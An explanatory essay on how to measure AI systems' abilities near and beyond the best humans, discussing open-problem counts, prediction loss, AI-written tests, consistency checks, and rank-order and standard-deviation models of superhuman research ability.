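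On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Of the 372, it solved 63% completely (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and another 27% in special cases. If OpenAI had posed only 400 similar problems, the same model would have produced about 37 results. The total mostly shows how many problems OpenAI posed, and the share solved is closer to a measure of ability.

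That share is often missing. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, it put the cost of each below $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. Counting failures also raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the computing cost of each October result at $100 to $1,000. If every failed attempt cost the same, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

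AI's results don't seem to be just a product of brute force. If computers were mainly searching through huge numbers of cases, they should be unusually good at finding counterexamples, since one is enough to refute a general claim. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21%. The rest mostly required a general argument, which is hard to find by trying cases.

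It can also be unclear who did the work. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A count of AI achievements has to either include such a result or leave it out, although the model may have supplied anything from one important step to the whole proof.

A count of resolved problems also doesn't record partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly x^(1/2). In October, OpenAI's model proved a bound of roughly x^(7/8). Nobody had previously proved a bound with any exponent below 1. For x = 10^16, the hypothesis gives a bound of about 10^8, and the proven bound is about 10^14. This large improvement in the exponent would not have changed a list of resolved problems. Where a problem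 has a number like this, tracking it is more informative than counting solutions.

The choice of list also matters. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models' pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's October results involved 90 of them. A list based on mentions in papers favours famous old problems, while one based on models' opinions may favour the kinds of problems that models rate as interesting. A list can also label a problem "open" when it has already been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing.

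A fairer test would fix the problems and the budget in advance and report the failures. The collection of open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* comes close to this, because a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of such a grid when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August 2026, mostly less interesting ones.

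Open problems also run out. Suppose a model can solve 32 of the 100 best-known problems, and its developers try it on all 100 at once. It will solve 32 in the first six months and none in the next six, even if its ability stays the same. A drop in the rate of solutions would therefore be weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. Willison's weblog quotes a warning that people are mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource, and that they may become scarce.

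### How well a model predicts text

Text is not at risk of running out in the same way. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates prediction loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 10% the loss would be 2.30, and at 100% it would be zero. The model's prediction loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss per token over a long text.

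This measure needs no human comparison because the model's predictions are checked against the text itself, so nobody has to grade them or know more than the model does. The text only has to be new to the model, since otherwise a low loss might reflect memory.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports two experiments in which people predicted worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. That model was useless for most office work, so being superhuman at prediction evidently didn't make it superhuman at much else. The level of a model's loss is therefore a poor measure of its other abilities by itself, and it is more interesting to see how those abilities change as the loss falls.

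In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use loss to compare models and to agree on safety limits. A model that predicts text well can also compress it into fewer bits, and Pachocki regards building better compressors as the main source of progress in AI. OpenAI's figures are easier to interpret as probabilities, so the last column gives e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

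| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss per token accumulate, as small errors per move do in chess. If one model's loss is 0.15 lower per token than another's, it gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times as high.

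OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would predict a slowdown.

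METR's comparison may make a delayed improvement look like a lasting acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve includes gains that would normally have arrived earlier. A rough calculation suggests this is worth taking seriously, since the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and autumn 2026. That averages about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier slope, not seven times. The next few models should help settle this, because a backlog of delayed gains would speed up progress only temporarily.

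There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its loss per token is 0.80, while another's average five characters and its loss per token is 0.90. The second model's loss is higher per token but lower per character, at 0.18 against 0.20. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Ord has pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that this mattered little for 19 open-weight models, whose losses on code, web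 pages and other material were strongly correlated.

### From loss to useful ability

Nobody has a good way to convert a loss into a list of things a model can do. After seeing OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but we know this only in hindsight and from one company's models, and it gives no reason to expect any particular ability at 0.70.

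One difficulty is that pretraining is only the first stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, to teach it to reason, write code and use tools. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction loss doesn't depend on that stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores are apparently on Epoch's index, where the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

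Ivanov estimated how much improvement the loss measure misses. He predicted the 19 models' scores on Epoch's index from their loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release. The best public models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace of improvement remained when loss was held constant (95% interval 35% to 75%). OpenAI's models may behave differently. Developers would also behave differently if they were no longer allowed to lower the loss and put all their effort into reinforcement learning.

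In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indices, including Epoch's, showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If it is right, a model's loss and its performance can diverge depending on how long the model may work on a problem.

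A fall in a model's loss is hard to judge when the lowest possible loss is unknown. Some text is unpredictable, such as a randomly generated password in code, so no model can reach a loss of zero. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, but 71% if it is 0.70. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the unknown minimum among four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

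They add that developers could manipulate the measure if regulators used it as a limit. For example, an extremely capable model would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z if it gave that letter a probability of zero, because −ln(0) is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but less obvious ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, would be harder to tell apart from ordinary engineering decisions.

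### Tests written by the AI itself

If people can't write questions hard enough for an AI, the AI could write questions for people. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* describes a proposal in which an AI would have to produce a test that human experts could not answer even with existing tools, including other language models. The AI would also need to have the answers, and people would have to be able to check and understand them once they saw them. Under the proposal, any system that can write such a test is obviously superintelligent.

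The disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture seems to fit. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for decades, but the disproof is a specific set of formulas, and anyone with algebra software can confirm that they have the required properties.

A commenter objected that it can be easy to construct a problem backwards from its answer. Examiners at Moscow State University did this in the Soviet era, when they gave Jewish applicants problems that had short solutions but were extremely hard to solve in an oral exam. Computers make it easier still. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. A schoolchild can meet every condition of the proposal by choosing a random password, computing its hash and asking the world's experts to find the password. The experts will fail, but they can check the answer in a moment once they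 see it.

There are two ways to try to repair the proposal. The first is to require that solutions not rely on a trick. The proposal's defender would be happy to call an AI superintelligent if it could pose mathematical questions of that sort that experts with good tools couldn't solve. This requirement excludes passwords, but somebody has to decide what counts as a trick, and people may judge that badly if they couldn't have found the solution themselves.

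The other reply, which is better, requires questions that people can't answer but another AI can, without seeing the key. This rules out the password puzzle, which AI systems can't solve either. Systems could also be compared by writing questions for each other and gaining points for solving them, which would give each system a rating like a chess program's. But two models trained on similar data might answer each other's questions because they know the same obscure facts, so a group of closely related models could look stronger than it is. The test also covers only work that is easy to check. It could rank AI systems far above the human level in mathematics, but not in advising on a country's economic policy.

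### Looking for contradictions

A system can be tested on questions with no answer key by checking whether its answers contradict each other. Even if nobody knows which answer is right, some combinations of answers can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found positions that a strong chess program evaluated very differently from equivalent ones, such as a mirror image. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. Another model changed its bail decision to release after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

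When a model's forecasts contradict each other, we can calculate at least how large the error is before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. The probabilities should add up to at most 100%, so together they are too high by at least 20 percentage points, whoever wins. If the model will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first candidate wins, and the same for a ticket on the second, a gambler can profit by selling it both tickets for $1.20, because at most one of them will pay out $1.

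Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generated sets of logically related questions, asked language models for probabilities and measured how much a gambler could gain from the contradictions. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency therefore offers some evidence of the quality of forecasts about the distant future, years before their outcomes are known.

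However, the correlation comes from models whose task was to forecast accurately, and consistency alone is easy to achieve. If a model answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, but its answers give no information about which is more likely. In the test of research judgement described earlier, swapping the order of two proposals exposed a real inconsistency, but passing that check would only have ruled out that particular mistake. Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers, which would improve its consistency score even if the answers became no more accurate.

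## How far above the best human is a system?

A chess rating or a prediction loss can show that one superhuman system is better than another, but neither gives most people a feel for how far either system is above the best human. People do have a feel for the difference between an ordinary mathematician and a great one, so several forecasters have tried to use differences among people as a unit for measuring ability beyond the human range.

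### From rarity to an IQ

The simplest measure is how rare a person would have to be to match the system. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies this measure to competition mathematics and expresses the result as an IQ. Test makers fit IQ scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the share of people who can do something can be converted into a score. The paper bases its figures on an American birth cohort of about 4.1 million.

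| Level reached | Rarity | SDs above the mean | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies for the AIME | 1 in 600 | 2.9 | 144 |
| Makes the US Olympiad team | 1 in 680,000 | 4.7 | 170 |
| Wins Olympiad gold | 1 in 820,000 | 4.7 | 171 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | 1 in 8 million | 5.2 | 177 |

AI reached the last row in July 2026, so on this scale its mathematical IQ was at least 177. At most about 50 people in the United States would be at that level.

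The conversion doesn't need very accurate counts. If nine out of ten Americans who could have earned a perfect score never took up competition mathematics, the true rarity would be 1 in 800,000, and the IQ would fall only from 177 to 171. But the IQ scale also gives little information about skill, because it reflects only rank order.

The method relies on counting people, so it stops working above the best human. The 6.3 SDs given earlier for the best of eight billion people correspond to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 250 would occur in one person in 10^23, which is far more people than have ever lived. Someone could still assign a machine an IQ of 250, but they would have to assume that the bell curve continues that far and have some other way to place the machine on it.

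The label also suggests broad ability, which, as discussed earlier, an AI system's score doesn't establish. The writer Gabriel Alfour argues that there is no coherent IQ for AI.

### The best person from many Earths

One way to extend a scale of human ability past the best human is to imagine more humans. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses this method to estimate how much better AI would become after matching top experts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the essay speculative. The essay proposes two models of how much AI would improve with a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

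In the rank-order model, a tenfold increase in effective compute moves a system up 20-fold in rank among human professionals, such as from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th. In both models, it also allows somewhat more and faster copies. Redwood Research assumes that the same factor applies anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. The ranking can be extended past first place by imagining ten Earths, each with its own best engineer. The best engineer across all ten would be as far ahead of the best on one Earth, in rank, as first place is ahead of tenth. A system that matched the best human engineer would, with ten times the effective compute, match the best engineer across 20 Earths.

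Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold, or six tenfold increases, in the year after AI took over all the research at an AI company. If each tenfold increase improves a system's rank by a factor of 20, six would improve it by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million. A system that started as the equal of the world's tenth-best AI researcher would then end the year as the equal of the best researcher from about six million Earths.

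The second model measures ability in SDs within a profession and assumes that it follows a bell curve. Each tenfold increase then adds about 1.2 SDs. In a profession of two million people, the scale looks like this:

| SDs above the median | Who is at that level |
|---|---|
| 0 | The millionth-best person |
| 1 | About the 300,000th |
| 2 | About the 50,000th |
| 3 | About the 2,700th |
| 4 | About the 63rd |
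| 5 | The best person from about 2 Earths |
| 6 | The best from about 500 |
| 7 | The best from about 400,000 |

Six tenfold increases add 7.2 SDs. Starting slightly below the best human, the system would end a little over 6 SDs above the best human, or about 11 above the median. On a bell curve, a person at that level would be the best from roughly 3 × 10^21 Earths.

No such person could exist. Redwood Research thinks human ability probably tops out at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median because brains have physical limits, so searching more Earths would eventually stop turning up better people. The model therefore has to assume instead that whatever makes some people better than others at a job is something AI can keep gaining, on the same scale, well beyond the limit for human brains.

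### Why the two models diverge

The models give similar results among ordinary good professionals but very different ones above the best. In the rank-order model, each tenfold increase in effective compute divides the share of people who are still better than the system by about 20, so after C such increases the share has shrunk in proportion to 10^(−1.3C). In the SD model, the share shrinks roughly like 10^(−kC²), where k is a constant, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its edge.

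Starting from the median, the first 1.2 SDs improve a person's rank by a factor of about 4 and the next 1.2 by a factor of 14. Further steps of the same size improve it by factors of about 50, 200 and 800. The rank-order model uses 20 every time. For a system that starts level with the best of two million people, the gap opens immediately:

| Tenfold increases | Rank-order model: best person from | SD model: best person from |
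|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 Earths | About 900 Earths |
| 2 | 400 | About 3 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | About 50 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | About 10^27 |

Redwood Research prefers the SD model overall. It suspects that rank order is more accurate right around the top of the human range, since AI has historically taken longer to get through that part than the SD model implies, but too pessimistic beyond it. It gives the example of Go, where the best program developers could build today might have three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. Redwood Research thinks today's program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

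That example is weaker than it looks. The rank-order model reaches a billion Earths after nearly seven tenfold increases. If the true figure for Go is three tenfold increases, the model predicts only the best player from 8,000 Earths, which is probably far too low. If it is eight, the model predicts the best player from 26 billion Earths, which may be fine. The argument works across the whole range only if no human from any number of Earths could beat the program, which is plausible but can't be checked.

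Chess ratings allow a rough test of the rank-order and SD models. On FIDE's July 2015 list, the best player was rated 2853 and the 44th-best about 2700. At that spacing, the rank-order model's 20-fold gain in rank near the top is worth about 120 Elo points. If chess has two million serious players, the gap between those two players is about 0.8 SD, so the SD model's 1.2 SDs are worth about 230 points. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which is close to the SD model's figure and twice the rank-order model's.

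This supports Redwood Research's preference only moderately, because Thompson and colleagues measured computing power without adjusting it for better algorithms, many of the programs were weaker than the best human, and the human spacing depends heavily on one exceptional player. The example also shows that a count of Earths means little by itself. The program rated 3558 in 2020 would be the best player from about 20 million Earths by the rank-order spacing and from tens of billions by the SD spacing. Of these figures, only the program's rating gap of 676 points over Carlsen's record comes from games.

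### Where the figure of 1.2 SDs comes from

Redwood Research calls its estimate "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". The estimate starts with exams that both people and models have taken. GPT-4, from 2023, beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs of human scores on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two main parts of the GRE graduate admission test, and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain was between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. Both models are now outdated, and the comparison can't be repeated with their successors because they score too close to the maximum on these exams.

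OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024 and early 2025, gave a similar result. o1 was about 1 SD better than its preview version on both Codeforces programming contests and the AIME, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1 on both. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1, and Redwood Research thinks a similar increase from the preview to o1 is plausible. These roughly equal gains in SDs fit the SD model better than the rank-order model.

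Other evidence suggests much faster gains. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the computing power, or around 4 SDs per tenfold increase. But progress within a single run can be misleadingly fast. The finished version, a larger network trained for much longer, seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same levels. Redwood Research also suspects that the gain would be closer to 1 SD if the program could not search ahead during a game.

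The highest estimate comes from brain size and IQ. Redwood Research repeats Grace's calculation with slightly different numbers and gets 6 SDs of IQ for a tenfold increase in brain size. But if a brain ten times the size corresponds to an AI model ten times the size trained on ten times the data, the model would need 100 times the computing power, and the estimate drops to 3 SDs per tenfold increase in computing power. People with larger brains may also be healthier or younger, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of size.

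The estimates range from under 1 SD to 6 SDs per tenfold increase, so six tenfold increases would give a total gain of about 5 to 36 SDs. Redwood Research gives most weight to the AI exam results because it expects that AI doing research would at first continue the existing trend in AI rather than the one in brains.

The SDs also come from different populations. The exam figures are based on everyone who sat the test, the Codeforces figures on people who enter programming contests, and the brain figures on the general population. Redwood Research then applies the result within a single profession, and admits that this is messy. If skill varies half as much within a profession as among the people who take an exam, a gain of 1.2 SDs on the exam would be a gain of 2.4 SDs within the profession.

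### The gap between median and best

A third approach takes the gap between a typical professional and the best one as a unit, and extends the scale above the best in steps of that size. It doesn't require counting people in the tail.

Redwood Research shows how to use this unit once AI has crossed part of the human range. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. If AI research then produced five more years' worth of progress at the same pace, the system would end 2.5 gaps above the best few. In a field of two million, the median employee might be 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few 4.5, so one gap is about 3 SDs and 2.5 gaps are about 7.5.

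That is very close to the 7.2 SDs from the effective-compute calculation, but the agreement isn't evidence for either estimate, because the two years and the five years are illustrative guesses. The method is also easy to misuse. If AI was already speeding up research threefold while it crossed the gap, a one-year crossing represents three years of ordinary progress, and five further years would bring 1.7 gaps instead of five.

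The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the gap to define superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) placed a "superintelligent AI researcher" two gaps above the best human researcher at a leading AI company. To estimate the size of a gap, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 times if the researchers differed only in research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Two gaps in taste multiply to 3.25², so research would go about 10 times as fast with the superintelligent researcher as with an AI that matched the best human.

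By December 2025 the group had a more exact definition. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a system's level s is its distance from the median researcher in SDs. To find it, one imagines drawing endless researchers from parallel Earths, looks up the percentile at which the system would fall and converts that into SDs with the bell curve. The threshold is then:

s(superintelligent) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

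The median is at zero, so a superintelligent researcher has to be three times as far above the median as the best human. In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best would be about 3.1 SDs above the median, which puts the threshold at 9.3 SDs. In a company of 100, the best would be about 2.5 SDs above the median and the threshold would be about 7.5. Hiring more people therefore raises the threshold for superintelligence, even if nobody's ability changes.

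The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem in its definition of general superintelligence, which requires a system to be two gaps above the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines the median professional as the median among everyone who took the SAT, if they had all trained for the job. The definition then doesn't depend on how many people enter each profession, but the gap is much wider. If the population were two million, the best person would be about 4.9 SDs above the median, and the threshold would be almost 15 SDs above it.

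Redwood Research's system, at about 11 SDs above the median of a field that size, would fall well short. But it would just pass the test for a superintelligent researcher, because adding two company-sized gaps of 3 SDs each to the level of the best few researchers gives 10.5 SDs. Two forecasters can agree exactly about a system's ability and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they measured the gap among different people.

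### How much better is nine SDs?

A position on the bell curve has practical meaning only when it is tied to a result. For AI research, the AI Futures Project uses research taste, measured as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A researcher with five times the taste makes five times as much progress with the same computing power for experiments.

The group's model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher 3.1 SDs higher, at the 99.9th percentile, at 3.7. It assumes that every SD multiplies taste by the same amount:

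taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

A researcher at the 90th percentile, 1.28 SDs above the median, has a taste of about 1.7. At 9.3 SDs, the threshold for a superintelligent researcher, the formula gives a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. That is 3.7², or about 14, times the taste of the best human, so such a system could make the same progress as the best human with about a fourteenth of the experiments.

One person who studied the model had no idea whether a researcher nine SDs above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. In reply, the model's defenders pointed to a survey of 12 people, which allows a check of the formula within the human range. If every SD has the same effect, taste should grow at the same rate per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top, so the ratio of the two rates should be 1. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers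 in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

The survey gives some reason to trust the formula up to about 3 SDs, though the defenders wanted people to take it "with a huge grain of salt". Twelve people gave opinions about colleagues, and nobody measured how much progress those colleagues' experiments had produced. The survey can't support the formula at 9.3 SDs, which is three times as far from the median as any researcher the respondents could have met.

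The model includes an upper limit on taste, so at high levels the multiplier rises more slowly than it would under the simple formula. The defenders consider that formula a good approximation only around the human range. Nobody knows where the limit is. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that it was at least 1,000 times the best human's taste, because they saw no sign of returns levelling off among top researchers and no reason for humans to be near the maximum. They compared this to guessing that something that has lasted for centuries will last for centuries more, and called the reasoning highly speculative.

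They also suggested that 1,000 Earths, or a million, would produce a person with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher. The group's later formula implies much less. If each Earth had one company of 1,000 researchers, the best person from 1,000 Earths would be about 4.75 SDs above the median and 1.65 SDs above the best person from one Earth, but would have only about twice that person's taste. A million Earths would raise this to between three and four times, and reaching ten times would take more than 100 trillion Earths. Either talent for research has a much fatter tail than the model assumes, or adding people is a poor way to get a superintelligent researcher. In both cases, the number of Earths and the number of gaps are not interchangeable measures.

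### How fast AI gains taste

The AI Futures Project also needs to know how quickly AI moves along this scale. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said the group looks at how fast AI crossed the human range in other fields and combines the results. The group's median settings from December 2025 imply that taste rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. On the group's scale that is about 1.35 SDs, close to Redwood Research's 1.2. The two estimates are not independent, since both rest on how AI has moved through the human range on other tasks, and Lifland commented on Redwood Research's essay before it was published.

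Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI improves at research taste, although he considered this the most important number for judging whether AI progress could become explosive. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports the first direct evidence, preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tested taste on tasks with verifiable answers and found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of the multiplier for one gap from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how fast AI gains taste by about a tenth. His colleague Brendan put the multiplier at 4.35. Two gaps apply the multiplier twice, so the estimate rises from about 14 times the best human's taste to 16 times with Lifland's figure or 19 with Brendan's.

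The same model, Opus 5, did poorly when Baig and colleagues tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Its accuracy was within the range expected from guessing. P-Zero Research used tasks with checkable results, while the safety test used researchers' opinions. So Opus 5 may have good research taste that the safety test fails to detect, or its taste may be good only in the kinds of research where results are quick to check. Until we know which, giving its research taste as a single number of SDs would be misleading.

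Some forecasts of very large gains do not need such a number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Most of its simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The research-taste assumption affects how suddenly AI would pull away from the best humans more than whether it would do so.

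### Do differences among people predict what lies beyond them?

All these methods assume that the next step above the best human resembles the last step below. Human data can't confirm this, because they stop at the best human, but there are some reasons to expect the steps to differ.

People and AI systems improve for different reasons. Grace's argument about the rocket cars applies here too. If the best researcher is mainly someone with few defects, removing the remaining defects may add little. An AI system that improves through more computing power and better algorithms could continue smoothly past the best human, and we couldn't use the distance between two humans to predict how far.

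The steps could also become more valuable above the human range. The world's best researcher competes with others who are nearly as good and who will soon find most of the ideas that researcher misses. A system clearly better than everyone would be the first to look for ideas that were too hard for any person, and many of them might be easy for it. Forecasters could look for this effect in people by comparing the tenth-best researcher in a field with the best, rather than the median with the best as the survey of eight did. An unusually large gap between the tenth-best and the best would be evidence for larger gains above the human range. On other tasks, extra ability may soon stop helping.

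A figure such as "6 SDs above the best researcher" is also only an average, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. Redwood Research expects AI to be radically superhuman at some parts of a job by the time it matches top experts at the whole job.

A unit based on results avoids some of these difficulties. If a system needs a tenth as many experiments as the best researcher to make the same progress, it is ten times as good by this measure, which doesn't depend on a bell curve or imaginary Earths. Researchers could test this directly by giving people and AI the same problems and the same computing budget. The test could replace the opinions of 12 people with a measurement, but like METR's human-relative cost, it would not work on problems the best researcher could not solve with any number of experiments.

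## How many copies of a top expert would equal one system?

A forecaster can ask how many copies of a top expert would match an AI system, instead of imagining people abler than the best human. The answer depends on why the system is better. If it just works faster, some number of copies may well match it, but there may be no such number if it can do something the expert can't.

### Speed, number and quality

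In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary work.

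Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is a human brain emulated on a fast computer. According to a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. A large company is the nearest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

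A system that is 100 times as fast as an expert can usually do the work of 100 experts by doing their jobs one after another. Adding more experts is a less effective way to make up for a lack of speed. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that a group can share a task only if the task divides into parts, that its members have to spend time communicating, and that each member still works at the same speed. Groups do bring together different knowledge and approaches, but according to the guide, one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

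How well copies substitute for speed also depends on how much luck the task involves. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast will find it ten times as soon, while ten people searching separately may be only a bit faster than one. If everyone needs about ten minutes to read the same documents, the quickest of the ten might finish in nine. But if the fact is equally likely to turn up at any moment, however long the search has lasted, ten searchers will on average find it in a tenth of the time one would take, which matches the gain from working ten times as fast.

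Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), quality is the hardest to replace. He thinks each kind could eventually lead to the others, for example if a large group of fast, human-level researchers designed a more intelligent system. That possibility matters for long-range forecasts, but it doesn't help measure what a system can do today.

### What more attempts can achieve

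If an expert has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and N copies of the expert try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an expert has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies solves it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. About 300 copies would raise the chance to 95%. A system that solves the problem 63% of the time is worth 100 copies of the expert on that problem. If the expert has no chance of solving it, the chance stays at zero for any number of copies.

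Some abilities do seem to be out of reach for any number of copies. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Someone cuts an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A million such children would see no better than one. Yet all the information still reaches the brain, and a computer could probably work out the original order by finding which fibres tend to be active together.

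How much it helps to add more experts depends greatly on whether each has no ability or just a little. Yampolskiy says that AI systems can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, and that people can't do this without computers. If 10,000 eye doctors guess at random and take a vote, the majority will be right half the time, but if each doctor is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

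Copies of one expert are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose an expert tries 100 hard problems and solves one. If the expert had a 1% chance on each, 100 copies would solve about 63 of them. If the expert knows the right method for one problem and would never think of it for the other 99, 100 copies would still solve only one. We can't tell from the expert's own record which case is true. A commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* makes this point about copied researchers, suggesting that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". (Einstein helped to found quantum physics, but he never accepted its standard interpretation.) The commenter adds that copies who divide up the literature will tend to follow the same references and duplicate one another's work.

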